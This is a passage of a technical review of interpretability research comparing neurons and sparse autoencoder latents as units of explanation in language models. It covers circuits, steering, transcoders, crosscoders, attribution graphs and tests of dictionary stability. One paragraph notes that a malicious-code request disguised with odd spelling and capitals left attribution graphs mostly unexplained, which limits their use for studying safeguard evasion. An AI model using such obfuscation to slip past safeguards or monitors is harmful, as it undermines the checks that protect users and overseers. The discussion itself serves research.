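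About a hundred neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and with about 200 both numbers were nearly perfect. A neuron that matters at two positions in the sentence counts twice in these totals. Circuits built from the latents of sparse autoencoders were no smaller, even though Arora and colleagues allowed those circuits to include the autoencoder's leftover error.

They also explain why neurons had looked so much worse in earlier comparisons. Those comparisons used the MLP's output, the vector it adds to the stream, as the "neuron" baseline, but every entry of that vector is a sum over all the neurons in the layer. Switching to the activations of the neurons themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better way of estimating influence closed most of the remaining gap. The standard method, integrated gradients, averages the output's sensitivity over many steps between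 two inputs and tends to be noisy in deep models. The replacement treats each non-linear step as linear around the given input and needs only one backward pass through the network.

In a second experiment, the instruction-tuned version of the model had to work out which state a city is in and then name that state's capital. Arora and colleagues found small sets of neurons for individual steps, such as mapping a city to its state, and could change the answer by changing those neurons' activations.

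These results are good evidence about dependence, but only for a narrow kind of task. The verb test isolates one grammatical difference. The neurons outside the circuit stay at their averages, so they still supply the information the sentences share, including that a verb should come next. Two hundred neurons are enough to choose between "does" and "do" once the rest of the model has narrowed the options to those two, but the test doesn't measure how many neurons an ordinary prediction takes.

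### A second look at the image network

Cammarata's October 2026 essay makes the much broader claim that the field, himself included, misread the image evidence. He now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which relays an interview in MIT Technology Review. This explanation, at least, can be tested by checking whether the neuron responds to V shapes on other objects and stops responding to cat faces drawn without one.

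Cammarata now says that in the circuit from *Zoom In*, no later part of the network recovers the car feature from the dog neurons. If so, the network wasn't storing the car feature in those neurons. He never saw another circuit like this one, and he knows of no published example.

The more important evidence comes from retraining. Cammarata trained versions of InceptionV1 with the same size and training data, but with architectural improvements that other researchers had since developed to help deep layers learn. Almost no last-layer neurons were easy to interpret in the original, but 99 to 100 percent were with the improvements. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader categories. One might respond to cars in general, where a larger network had separate neurons for many kinds of car. If a shortage of neurons forced networks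 to combine unrelated things, many neurons in the small versions should have responded to unrelated things.

This is a problem for the old argument because it shows that having too few neurons did not make the mess in InceptionV1's last layer inevitable. It also shows that the readability of neurons depends on the architecture. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* gives a counterexample from AlexNet, another early image network, where neurons explained the network less completely than principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. People also found the neuron-based explanations less clear. Cammarata could accept this result, since AlexNet lacks the later improvements. But completeness is a separate requirement from readability, because even if each neuron has a clear meaning, the network's behaviour may depend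 on patterns across many of them.

Cammarata reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba. He estimates that roughly 90 percent of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. He found similar results in much larger models, with up to trillions of parameters.

The figure is higher than it would be if it counted whole neurons instead of poles. A neuron that handles one topic with positive activations and an unrelated topic with negative ones counts as two clean poles. If 90 percent of poles are clean and the two poles of a neuron are independent, only 81 percent of neurons have two clean poles. Counting poles is defensible because the two poles write opposite vectors and can't both be active at once, but the 90 percent figure differs from the 1.7 percent of 2023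 in the unit counted as well as in the model and tools used.

### What counts as one job

The estimate also depends on how strong an activation must be for the researcher to count it. Cammarata's examples include a neuron for Donald Trump that responds more weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with Trump, and a neuron for the Titanic that responds more weakly to sea voyages in general and to steam engines. When he counted only strong activations, about 97 percent of the poles in the small samples he examined most closely were not arbitrary mixtures.

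The other line separates related meanings from unrelated ones. Cammarata explains most of the apparent mixtures by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron develops offshoots of what it already detects during training, then offshoots of those offshoots. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then the word "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might well call it polysemantic. The neuron's training history gives a reason for the grouping, which is better evidence than a label invented afterwards. Still, an imaginative observer can find some connection between almost any two things, so "one main job with related offshoots" is hard to refute unless someone decides beforehand what would count as unrelated.

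Cammarata treats the percentage as a rough indication and thinks it matters more to know why things share a neuron than to settle on a number. He also warns that tools can make a neuron look more mixed than it is. The Titanic neuron seemed to have several unrelated functions until he noticed that it often fires when "boat" is the next word. The tool had missed this because it looked only at the text before the neuron fired.

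*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* includes objections to the essay from three other researchers. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01 percent of the best models' inner workings, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant change to the outlook for interpretability. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far, and said that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

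Hilton's objection and Cammarata's estimate can both be right, because someone could label 90 percent of neuron poles and still understand very little of what the model does with them. Potts's complaint was harder to answer in October, when the evidence for language models was mostly audits and examples. Three weeks later, Cammarata's group published more systematic tests.

### Dropping the weak activations

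*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) sets out three ways neurons could have failed as units. Single neurons might rarely play an identifiable role, they might respond strongly to inputs too varied for a short description to fit, or their descriptions might be too vague to predict when they fire. The tests used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each MLP layer consists of many small blocks called experts and a router chooses a few of them for each token.

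To find out how many activations matter, the researchers kept only the strongest expert neuron activations in each layer for each token and set the rest to zero. Keeping 320 of 4,096, which drops 92.2 percent, raised the model's loss by only 2.9 percent. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token. A rise from 2.0 to 2.058, for example, means that the model gives the correct token about 6 percent less probability on average. The dropped neurons still matter, because a neuron that is weak on one token may be among the strongest on another.

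To study neurons' roles, they then traced which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped these connections into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. One exception was a neuron for Colorado that had a rare second mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic, but claim that a neuron's strong activations serve a small number of functions, which a short description can cover.

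To test the descriptions, AI agents ran experiments on a neuron and wrote a summary of what it does. A separate model then had to use the summary in three ways.

- It predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage, with 95 percent accuracy when the alternative was random text.
- It simulated the neuron token by token where activations were high. Ablating a neuron does some damage to the model's predictions, and putting the simulated values in its place recovered 73 percent of what could be restored.
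- It wrote new text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The first of these tests gives the weakest evidence, because random text is an easy contrast. Even a summary as loose as "something about ships" would often separate passages about the Titanic from random ones. A harder test would use closely related passages that don't activate the neuron. The simulation is more demanding because it scores the description by how much it helps the network's own predictions, and so connects firing with dependence. The synthesis test also goes beyond existing examples, since a wrong description would give the model little guidance about what to write. All three tests concern strong activations, which is consistent with the finding that most of a neuron's influence comes from roughly the top and bottom 3 percent of its range.

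### Larger models, experts and unusual text

The sparsity figure comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeats the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, counting how many neurons each model has to keep per token to stay within the same 2.9 percent rise in loss.

The share of neurons fell as models grew, from 37.9 percent in the smallest model of Google's Gemma 3 family to 21.5 percent in the largest. The number of neurons making up that share still rose, because the total grew 36-fold while the share fell by less than half. The table lists the dense families, in which every neuron runs on every token.

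| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

These figures are far higher than the 200 neurons that determine a verb. The difference is due partly to the task, since the model now has to predict every next token in ordinary text, and partly to the method, which sets neurons to zero rather than to their average. Even so, an explanation with 286,000 parts for a single token is too long for anyone to read.

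I don't think this shows, at least not directly, that neurons are the wrong units. A larger model may represent more about each token, and each neuron involved could still have one clear function. The test is also stricter for better models because the loss budget is relative. A rise of 2.9 percent allows 0.087 points of extra loss if the loss started at 3, but only 0.058 if it started at 2. So some of the increase may come from the measure itself. The study does undermine the assumption that something sparse is easy to understand, because an account of a whole prediction gets longer as models grow and would need some way of grouping neurons into larger parts.

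Tigges and colleagues tested a mixture-of-experts model that has a shared expert, which runs on every token, in addition to the experts that the router selects. They left the shared expert untouched. inneratom-ai calculate that including it raises the share of active neurons the model keeps from 7.8 percent to about 18 percent. Ranking all the neurons together and dropping the weakest gives the same loss with 12 percent. The model is still sparse by this measure, though less so than the original figure suggests.

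The router may also partly explain why the neurons look so selective. It sorts tokens before they reach the experts, so each expert's neurons only have to distinguish between the tokens sent to that expert. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. This suggests that much of the selectivity in those models comes from the sorting. inneratom-ai has not run this check on the model from Tigges and colleagues' paper, in which the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is. Routing can't explain Cammarata's estimate for Qwen3-32B, because that model is dense.

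Another worry is that a description of a neuron may work on familiar text but fail in situations that nobody has seen before. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that the point of interpretability is to anticipate behaviour in those situations. The essay proposes testing neurons on nonsense, on system prompts and other documents that training emphasises, on attempts to break a model's safeguards, and on odd tokens known to produce strange behaviour. It also suggests patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, such as a random artificial environment whose next observation the model must predict from the previous ones. Its minimum standard is that an explanation should tell us more about what the model will do than reading the prompt does.

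An average loss can't settle this question, since rare inputs hardly affect it. If the weak activations that Tigges and colleagues dropped were essential for one prompt in ten thousand, dropping them would barely change the average loss.

### Two unrelated concepts at once

Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic fellows, interpreted each neuron's output vector with the J-lens, a tool that shows which concepts are present in a model's middle layers (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*). In about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

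The 99 percent can include neurons that aren't monosemantic. The John neuron, for example, fires on two unrelated kinds of text but adds only one concept each time. A neuron could also add one concept with positive activations and a different one with negative activations. The result is evidence against the idea that the vector w usually combines unrelated things that later layers have to separate. The finding relies on the J-lens, so a second concept could go unnoticed if part of w has an effect that the lens doesn't pick up.

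Shone and Dunlap also answered two older objections. They moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. Some researchers had found that representations change from layer to layer, which would make it hard to relate neurons in different layers. Shone and Dunlap agreed with earlier findings that facts are spread over many neurons, since they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so one could still see how the model recalled it.

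The last result suggests one way a network could store more facts than it has neurons. It could represent each fact with several neurons that it also uses for other facts, as it uses the John neuron for both a hacking tool and a Gospel. A thousand neurons taken five at a time give more than eight trillion combinations, far more than the number of facts the weights could store. Each neuron would contribute something that makes sense by itself, unlike in the arrangement that *Zoom In* proposed, where a dog neuron's contribution to representing the car would be unintelligible by itself.

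### Superposition in the stream but not in the neurons

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, thinks the theory of superposition can be right even if neurons are mostly readable, because researchers looked for superposition in the wrong place. Linda Linsefors, who has worked on toy models of computation in superposition, expects a well-trained model using close to its full capacity to compress features in the residual stream, as almost perpendicular directions, but not in the MLP neurons. A model with capacity to spare would not need to compress anything.

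Her first reason is that superposition in both the stream and the neurons would create too much noise. Interference in the stream is tolerable if the neurons can remove it. Second, the stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, so nearly 459,000 neurons write to a stream of 4,096 numbers. At most 4,096 of their output vectors could be at right angles to each other. A single MLP layer, by contrast, has only three and a half times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Third, a network could in principle compensate for the noise by correcting errors, but Linsefors thinks the drawbacks would probably outweigh the benefits. Her last reason comes from parameter decomposition, a method that splits a network's weights into simpler pieces. This method produced fewer active pieces in the MLP layers than there are neurons, whereas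 superposition in the neurons would lead one to expect more.

The argument fits the measurements of 2026 well. It would explain why single entries of the stream mean so little while many neurons have short descriptions, and why Arora and colleagues got circuits 100 times smaller by moving from MLP outputs to neurons. It is weaker as a general rule. Some of the small networks described earlier learned to compute more features than they had neurons, so interference doesn't rule out superposition in neurons. Whether superposition helps a network depends on how rare the features are and which kinds of error training penalizes, and nobody knows either in enough detail to calculate the answer for a real language model. The strength of the evidence from parameter decomposition also depends on how completely the method finds the pieces.

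On Linsefors's view, neurons could explain only part of the model even if each one responded to a single feature. Someone with access to the whole model can record what each neuron adds to the residual stream. But attention also adds to the stream, and its output doesn't pass through a non-linear function that acts on each number separately, which would mark out individual units. To interpret what attention adds, or the stream as a later layer receives it, a researcher still has to find directions that the architecture doesn't supply.

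## Directions learned by sparse autoencoders as the units

Researchers usually find such directions by training a second network. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large dictionary of directions from examples and is trained to rebuild each activation from only a few of these directions. Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent. Many papers call latents "features", but a latent may not match anything the model uses.

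### One activation, step by step

To train an SAE, a researcher runs the language model on a large amount of text and records the activation at one place, such as the residual stream halfway through the model. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used 8 billion recorded activations from a very small model. The SAE's encoder turns each activation x into a list f of M strengths, one for each latent, and its decoder tries to rebuild x from them:

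f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M + b_dec

Here dᵢ is the direction of latent i, and the two b's are adjustable offsets. M is usually much larger than the number of entries in x. Training adjusts the encoder, the directions and the offsets to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + … + f_M‖d_M‖)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty, which increases with the total strength of the active latents, and λ sets its weight. The penalty includes the length of each direction because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making every strength tiny and every direction long.

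Bricken and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to find the few directions that make up a vector, although stronger algorithms exist. They chose the SAE, whose encoder is about as powerful as one of the model's own MLP layers, because a stronger algorithm might recover features that the model cannot access.

Suppose a dictionary for the coloured shapes has five latents. Red, blue, circle and square each have their own axis. The fifth, glossy, has to share those axes, and its direction is (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5). A vivid red circle gives the activation (3, 0, 2, 0). If the encoder takes the dot product of the activation with each direction, it gets 3 for red, 2 for circle, 0 for blue and square, and 0.5 for glossy, although the circle isn't glossy. The table shows four ways of dealing with this false positive.

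| Rule | Red | Circle | Glossy | Rebuilt activation | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no offset | 3 | 2 | 0.5 | (3.25, 0.25, 1.75, −0.25) | 0.25 |
| ReLU, offset of −0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0 | (2.5, 0, 1.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| TopK, keeping two latents | 3 | 2 | 0 | (3, 0, 2, 0) | 0 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 2 for glossy and 1 for the rest | 3 | 2 | 0 | (3, 0, 2, 0) | 0 |

The offset removes the false alarm but also makes the correct strengths too low. The L1 penalty causes the same problem, known as shrinkage. For the red latent alone, the loss is (3 − f)² + λf, which is smallest when f is 3 − λ/2. The best f is therefore always below the true strength of 3.

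TopK avoids this by keeping the k largest strengths and setting the others to zero, so it needs no penalty. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI adopted it in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). Its weakness is that it uses the same number of latents for every token. For example, a patch of red with no shape gives (3, 0, 0, 0), where the red latent has strength 3 and the glossy latent 1.5. TopK with k = 2 has to keep both, although only red is present. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) fixes only the average number of latents per token over a batch, so simple inputs can use fewer.

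JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold. It sets strengths below the threshold to zero and leaves those above it unchanged, so the red patch no longer activates glossy. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) trained JumpReLU SAEs with a penalty on the number of active latents instead of their total strength. Because this number changes in jumps, a tiny change to a threshold usually has no effect that training can use. They therefore estimated the average effect from strengths close to the threshold. On Google's Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU SAEs rebuilt activations at least as accurately as TopK SAEs with the same number of active latents. People and automated raters found randomly chosen latents from both about equally easy to interpret.

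### The two monosemanticity papers

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer model with 512 neurons. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on the neurons' activations and focused on one with 4,096. In the test where the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, the median latent scored 12. The rater was one of the researchers but didn't know whether each example came from a neuron or a latent. The examples covered each unit's whole range of activation strengths, because many neurons look consistent if one sees only their strongest activations. The gap was large, though the sample was small, at 162 units.

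One latent responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which the latent was active. That share rose from 25 percent when the latent was barely active to 98 percent when it was strongly active. Removing the latent made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. No single neuron was equivalent to the latent, and the closest match responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

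In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) addressed the worry that the method would work only in tiny models by applying it to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic then offered to the public. They trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. In each, an average of fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and together these explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations.

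Some of these latents were surprisingly abstract. One was active on mistakes in computer code, including division by zero and misspelled variable names in three programming languages, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. The latent for the Golden Gate Bridge was active on mentions of the bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, even though the SAE was trained only on text.

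Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, did most of the judging. It rated about a thousand examples for each of four hand-picked latents, on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (clear match with the latent's description). Text that strongly activated a latent nearly always matched its description. In a fairer test, Claude wrote descriptions of 100 random latents and 100 random neurons, then used them to predict activations on new text. Its predictions were more accurate for the latents. Both tests mainly check whether the concept is present when the latent is active. Templeton and colleagues had more trouble testing whether the latent is active whenever the concept is present.

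The dictionaries were also far from complete. Claude could name every London borough, but the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60 percent of them. Whether a concept had its own latent depended mostly on how common it was. A dictionary was more likely than not to include a concept that occurred at least about once in every N tokens, where N is the number of latents that are ever active. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion such latents. Only about 12 million of the largest dictionary's 34 million latents were ever active in a sample of 10 million tokens. Templeton and colleagues thought their dictionaries were probably orders of magnitude short of a full list of concepts, and that getting a full list with their methods would take more computing power than training Claude had.

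A missing latent doesn't imply missing information, since several broader latents can identify a concept together. A better test puts the activation rebuilt from the whole dictionary back into the model and measures how much performance drops. The usual score compares this drop with the drop from setting the activation to zero. By that measure, Gao and colleagues' dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4 preserved 98.2 percent of performance. But zeroing the residual stream is so destructive that even poor reconstructions get high scores. Gao and colleagues also found that GPT-4 with the rebuilt activations performed about as well as a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's computing power.

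### What steering can and cannot show

Researchers can test a latent's label by steering, which means setting the latent to a chosen strength c while the model runs. This amounts to replacing x with

x + (c − fᵢ)dᵢ

In the toy example, setting circle to 0 and square to 2 changes the activation for the red circle, (3, 0, 2, 0), into the activation for a red square, (3, 0, 0, 2).

Templeton and colleagues set the Golden Gate Bridge latent to ten times its highest observed value, and Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. When they turned up the code-error latent, Claude produced an error message for code that had no mistake. When they turned the same latent far down, Claude gave the output that faulty code would have produced without the bug. Turning up another latent, which was active on functions that add numbers, made Claude answer 3 for code that multiplied 1 by 2.

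This is good evidence that the directions affect behaviour in the way their labels predict, because the researchers chose the labels from texts where the latents were active and then tested them on prompts where the latents were inactive. But many of the tests set a latent to several times its normal maximum, and the model may use the direction differently at ordinary strengths.

Ablation at ordinary strengths is more informative about how a model normally uses its latents. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude a sentence in which John says he wants to be alone and asked how John feels. The two latents that contributed most to "sad" over "happy" were one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness. Other latents matter much less than their activations suggest. In *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, Chen (2026) searched two open models for latents whose activations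 differed between right and wrong answers. Suppressing most of the latents that tracked only incorrectness had almost no effect on accuracy, but suppressing those that tracked only uncertainty severely reduced it. Researchers may be able to tell in advance which latents will steer a model, since Goel, Kauvar and Turner reported in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for May 2026 that a latent's connections to later parts of the model predict this.

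Steering also can't show that a latent is a single unit, because a latent can steer a model reliably even if it mixes two features or captures only part of one. For example, adding the sum of the red and circle directions to an activation would make the shape both redder and more circular, as we would expect from a latent labeled "red circle".

### Decomposing a computation

An SAE describes what an activation contains but not how the model computed it. Several variants keep the encoder, the dictionary and the sparsity but change the input and the reconstruction target.

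| Method | Reads | Rebuilds |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | One activation | The same activation |
| Transcoder | The input to an MLP layer | That layer's output |
| Crosscoder | Activations from several layers or models | All of those activations |
| Cross-layer transcoder | The residual stream at one layer | MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones |

A transcoder learns to imitate an MLP layer, so its error term is ‖MLP(x) − x̂‖². Its advantage is that connections between latents become simple. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, showed that an earlier latent i contributes directly to a later latent j by

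fᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

where eⱼ is the vector of weights with which the later latent reads the stream. Only the strength fᵢ depends on the text. If it is 4 and the dot product is 0.5, the contribution is 2. The dot product comes from the weights alone and applies to every input, so researchers can study a connection without running any text through the model. In a blind comparison on a model with 410 million parameters, they found 41 of 50 transcoder latents interpretable, against 38 of 50 SAE latents.

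A crosscoder gives each latent one activation strength but a separate direction for every layer. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, trained one on all the layers of an 18-layer model. The crosscoder described the whole model more concisely than 18 separate SAEs because it didn't repeat a persistent concept at each layer. The latents' directions often changed considerably from layer to layer. *fmxcoders* (2026) casts doubt on how much of this structure spans layers. Standard crosscoder latents have directions of similar length across the layers, but on average only one or two layers determine when a latent is active.

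Crosscoders can also compare two models, such as a model before and after chat training. A latent whose vector has zero length in the original model looks like a concept that chat training added. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that the L1 penalty used to train crosscoders itself produces the neat separation of latents into those specific to the original model, those specific to the chat model, and those shared by both.

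Suppose a latent with strength 1 should contribute a vector of length 1 in the chat model and 0.1 in the original. If λ is 0.2, dropping the second vector adds 0.01 to the error but saves 0.02 in penalty. Training therefore sets that vector to zero, and the concept looks new although the original model had a weak version of it. The crosscoder may also rebuild a shared concept from different latents in the two models. Minder and colleagues checked how well the supposedly new latents explained the original model's activations and found that many were not new. Using BatchTopK greatly reduced the problem and left some latents that do seem specific to chat training, including several related to refusing requests.

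### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph links latents to explain how a model arrived at a particular output. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used cross-layer transcoders to build these graphs for an 18-layer model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They first replaced all the MLP layers with the transcoder. In the 18-layer model, this replacement chose the same next token as the original for half of the test prompts.

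For each prompt, they then made the replacement match the original exactly by adding back the leftover errors and fixing the attention patterns at their values from the original run. With the errors and attention patterns fixed, each latent's input is a sum of contributions from tokens, earlier latents and error terms. Each contribution is an arrow in the graph, which can have millions of arrows. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the graph's nodes and loses about a fifth of the explanation.

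One prompt was "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completed with "DAG". The graph showed one path from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to latents that promote that word's first letter in the right position, and then to latents that promote "DAG".

The exact match is built in, so it doesn't show that the original model works the same way. Testing that requires changing something in the original model and comparing the effects with the graph's predictions. When Ameisen and colleagues ablated latents, the graph's estimate of one latent's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. Predictions for the layer right after a change were fairly accurate, but the errors grew over later layers.

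Some graphs also leave out important parts of the computation. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", the graph traces the prediction "Sally" back to the earlier "Sally". It doesn't show why the model attended to that word, because the method takes the attention patterns as given. When a request for malicious code was disguised with odd spelling and capitals, the graph consisted almost entirely of unexplained error at the disguised words. This seriously limits the graphs' use for studying attempts to evade a model's safeguards.

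### How researchers use the tools in 2026

Learned dictionaries are still among the standard tools of interpretability. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap wrote that most interpretability tools relied on SAEs and transcoders, on directions in the residual stream, or on models that describe activations in words. An undated estimate in Shallow Review's *Sparse Coding* is that 50 to 100 full-time researchers work in this area.

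Many applications involve finding changes within or between models. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) uses crosscoders to follow latents through snapshots of a model taken during training. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) adapts crosscoders to cases where further training on a narrow task changes a model only slightly. To monitor models while they run, *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) trains classifiers on the latents of GPT-4o. Its comparison of these classifiers with ordinary probes belongs under error detection.

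Some researchers have become less enthusiastic about SAEs. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda recalls that his team at Google DeepMind spent most of 2024 on them. He now says bluntly that the ambition of near-complete reverse engineering contributed little to one of the team's later successes, which came from subtracting the activations for one prompt from those for another.

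Anthropic has also developed an alternative to sparse autoencoders that has no fixed dictionary. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. They used this method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and checked the findings with other techniques.

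### What the method assumes

Each of these dictionaries splits activations into separate parts, but an SAE would do this to any data. An SAE reconstructs each activation by adding parts together, so using one assumes that the parts combine linearly. It also assumes that the parts are one-dimensional, because each latent can contribute only multiples of one direction.

The second assumption is false for a colour wheel, where two numbers place each hue on a circle. An SAE with eight evenly spaced latents, one active at a time, can rebuild any hue with a squared error of at most 0.15. With sixteen latents, the limit falls to 0.04. Someone could label each latent in either dictionary with the name of a colour, but the network does not divide hue into eight or sixteen separate units.

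Training for sparsity can also combine features that the network represents separately. Separate latents for red and circle reconstruct (1, 0, 1, 0) with a total strength of 2, but a single latent for red circles needs a strength of only 1.41. The L1 penalty therefore favours the combined latent if the dictionary has room for it. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary could give every possible activation its own latent, which would make every reconstruction perfect with only one active latent but explain nothing.

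The last assumption is that the inventory of units has a fixed size, because the researcher chooses the number of latents before training. Templeton and colleagues' smallest dictionary had one latent for San Francisco, which corresponded to two latents in the next dictionary and eleven in the largest. Bricken and colleagues had seen similar splitting and conjectured that a large enough dictionary would eventually recover a true list of features. But adding latents would also keep dividing the colour wheel, which is continuous and has no true list of parts.

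An SAE's discrete latents are not evidence that the model itself has discrete parts. People's ability to interpret the latents is better evidence of real structure, because the SAE's training loss doesn't reward latents for having a short description or a predictable effect on the output.

Researchers can test whether a fixed list of units exists by comparing dictionaries of different sizes. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) argue that if such a list exists, larger dictionaries should keep the common latents of smaller ones and add rarer ones, including latents for specific concepts alongside those for the general concepts they belong to. They report that this holds for dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents, trained on two models that turn texts into vectors.

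## Testing whether learned directions belong to the network or to the method

If a layer has one true list of units, a method that finds them should return the same list when a researcher repeats the training from a different random start, enlarges the dictionary or uses other text. These comparisons test uniqueness. Other tests measure quality, such as how accurately the latents rebuild activations or how easily people can describe the latents. Two quite different dictionaries can score equally well on quality, so a good score is only weak evidence of uniqueness.

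| Test | What the researcher compares | Expected result if the latents are the network's own units | Bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated training | Dictionaries that differ only in their random seed | The same latents come back | Uniqueness |
| Change of size or text | Small and large dictionaries, or dictionaries for different texts | The common latents persist | Uniqueness |
| Stitching | A dictionary with and without latents from a larger one | Beyond some size, no added latent helps | Completeness |
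| Leftover error | An activation and the part that the dictionary fails to rebuild | Little is left, and it has no structure | Completeness |
| Random baseline | A normal dictionary and one with random weights in the network or the dictionary | The normal dictionary scores clearly higher | Whether a quality score measures anything learned |
| Known answer | Latents and the features that generated artificial data | Every feature has a matching latent | Whether the method works when its assumptions hold |

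### Training the same dictionary twice

SAE training starts from random weights, so the simplest check is to change the seed that generates them and keep everything else fixed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs on an MLP layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model. The SAEs had about 32,000 latents each and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

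Latents come in no particular order, so the researchers paired them across runs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity (the dot product of two directions scaled to length 1). A latent counted as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors were both matched to the same partner, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42 percent of the latents met this standard, and only 30 percent did in a dictionary of 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B. Adding more runs increased the share of latents with a match slowly. With nine seeds, about 35 percent of the latents in a typical Pythia dictionary still had no match in any of the other eight.

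These figures are evidence against the idea that one run finds the true list, but they are far above chance. The Pythia activations have 768 dimensions, where even the best match among 32,000 random directions would rarely exceed a similarity of 0.2. However, a similarity of 0.7 allows an angle of about 45 degrees, so directions labeled "shared" can still differ substantially.

Some of the unmatched latents had clear meanings. One activated on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could predict fairly well which texts would activate it. The latent paired with it in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10. A single run therefore misses directions that people would find interesting.

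Paulo and Belrose attribute the problem to the training loss, which has many local optima. A defender of SAEs could reply that the true list exists but training often fails to reach it. Longer training did increase the overlap. But when Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues extended training to 10 billion tokens in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8 percent, so more training alone doesn't seem to be enough.

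### Unstable latents in a stable region

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a similar decoder direction. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95 percent of the runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5 percent. About 52 percent were stable and 10 percent unstable. These latents look more reproducible than those of Paulo and Belrose, probably in part because the dictionaries were smaller and their test didn't require encoder vectors to match.

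Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents mattered much less than stable ones for reconstruction and for predicting the next token, even when they removed four times as many unstable latents to make up for their lower activity. The unstable latents also tended to have shallower descriptions, such as a particular string of letters.

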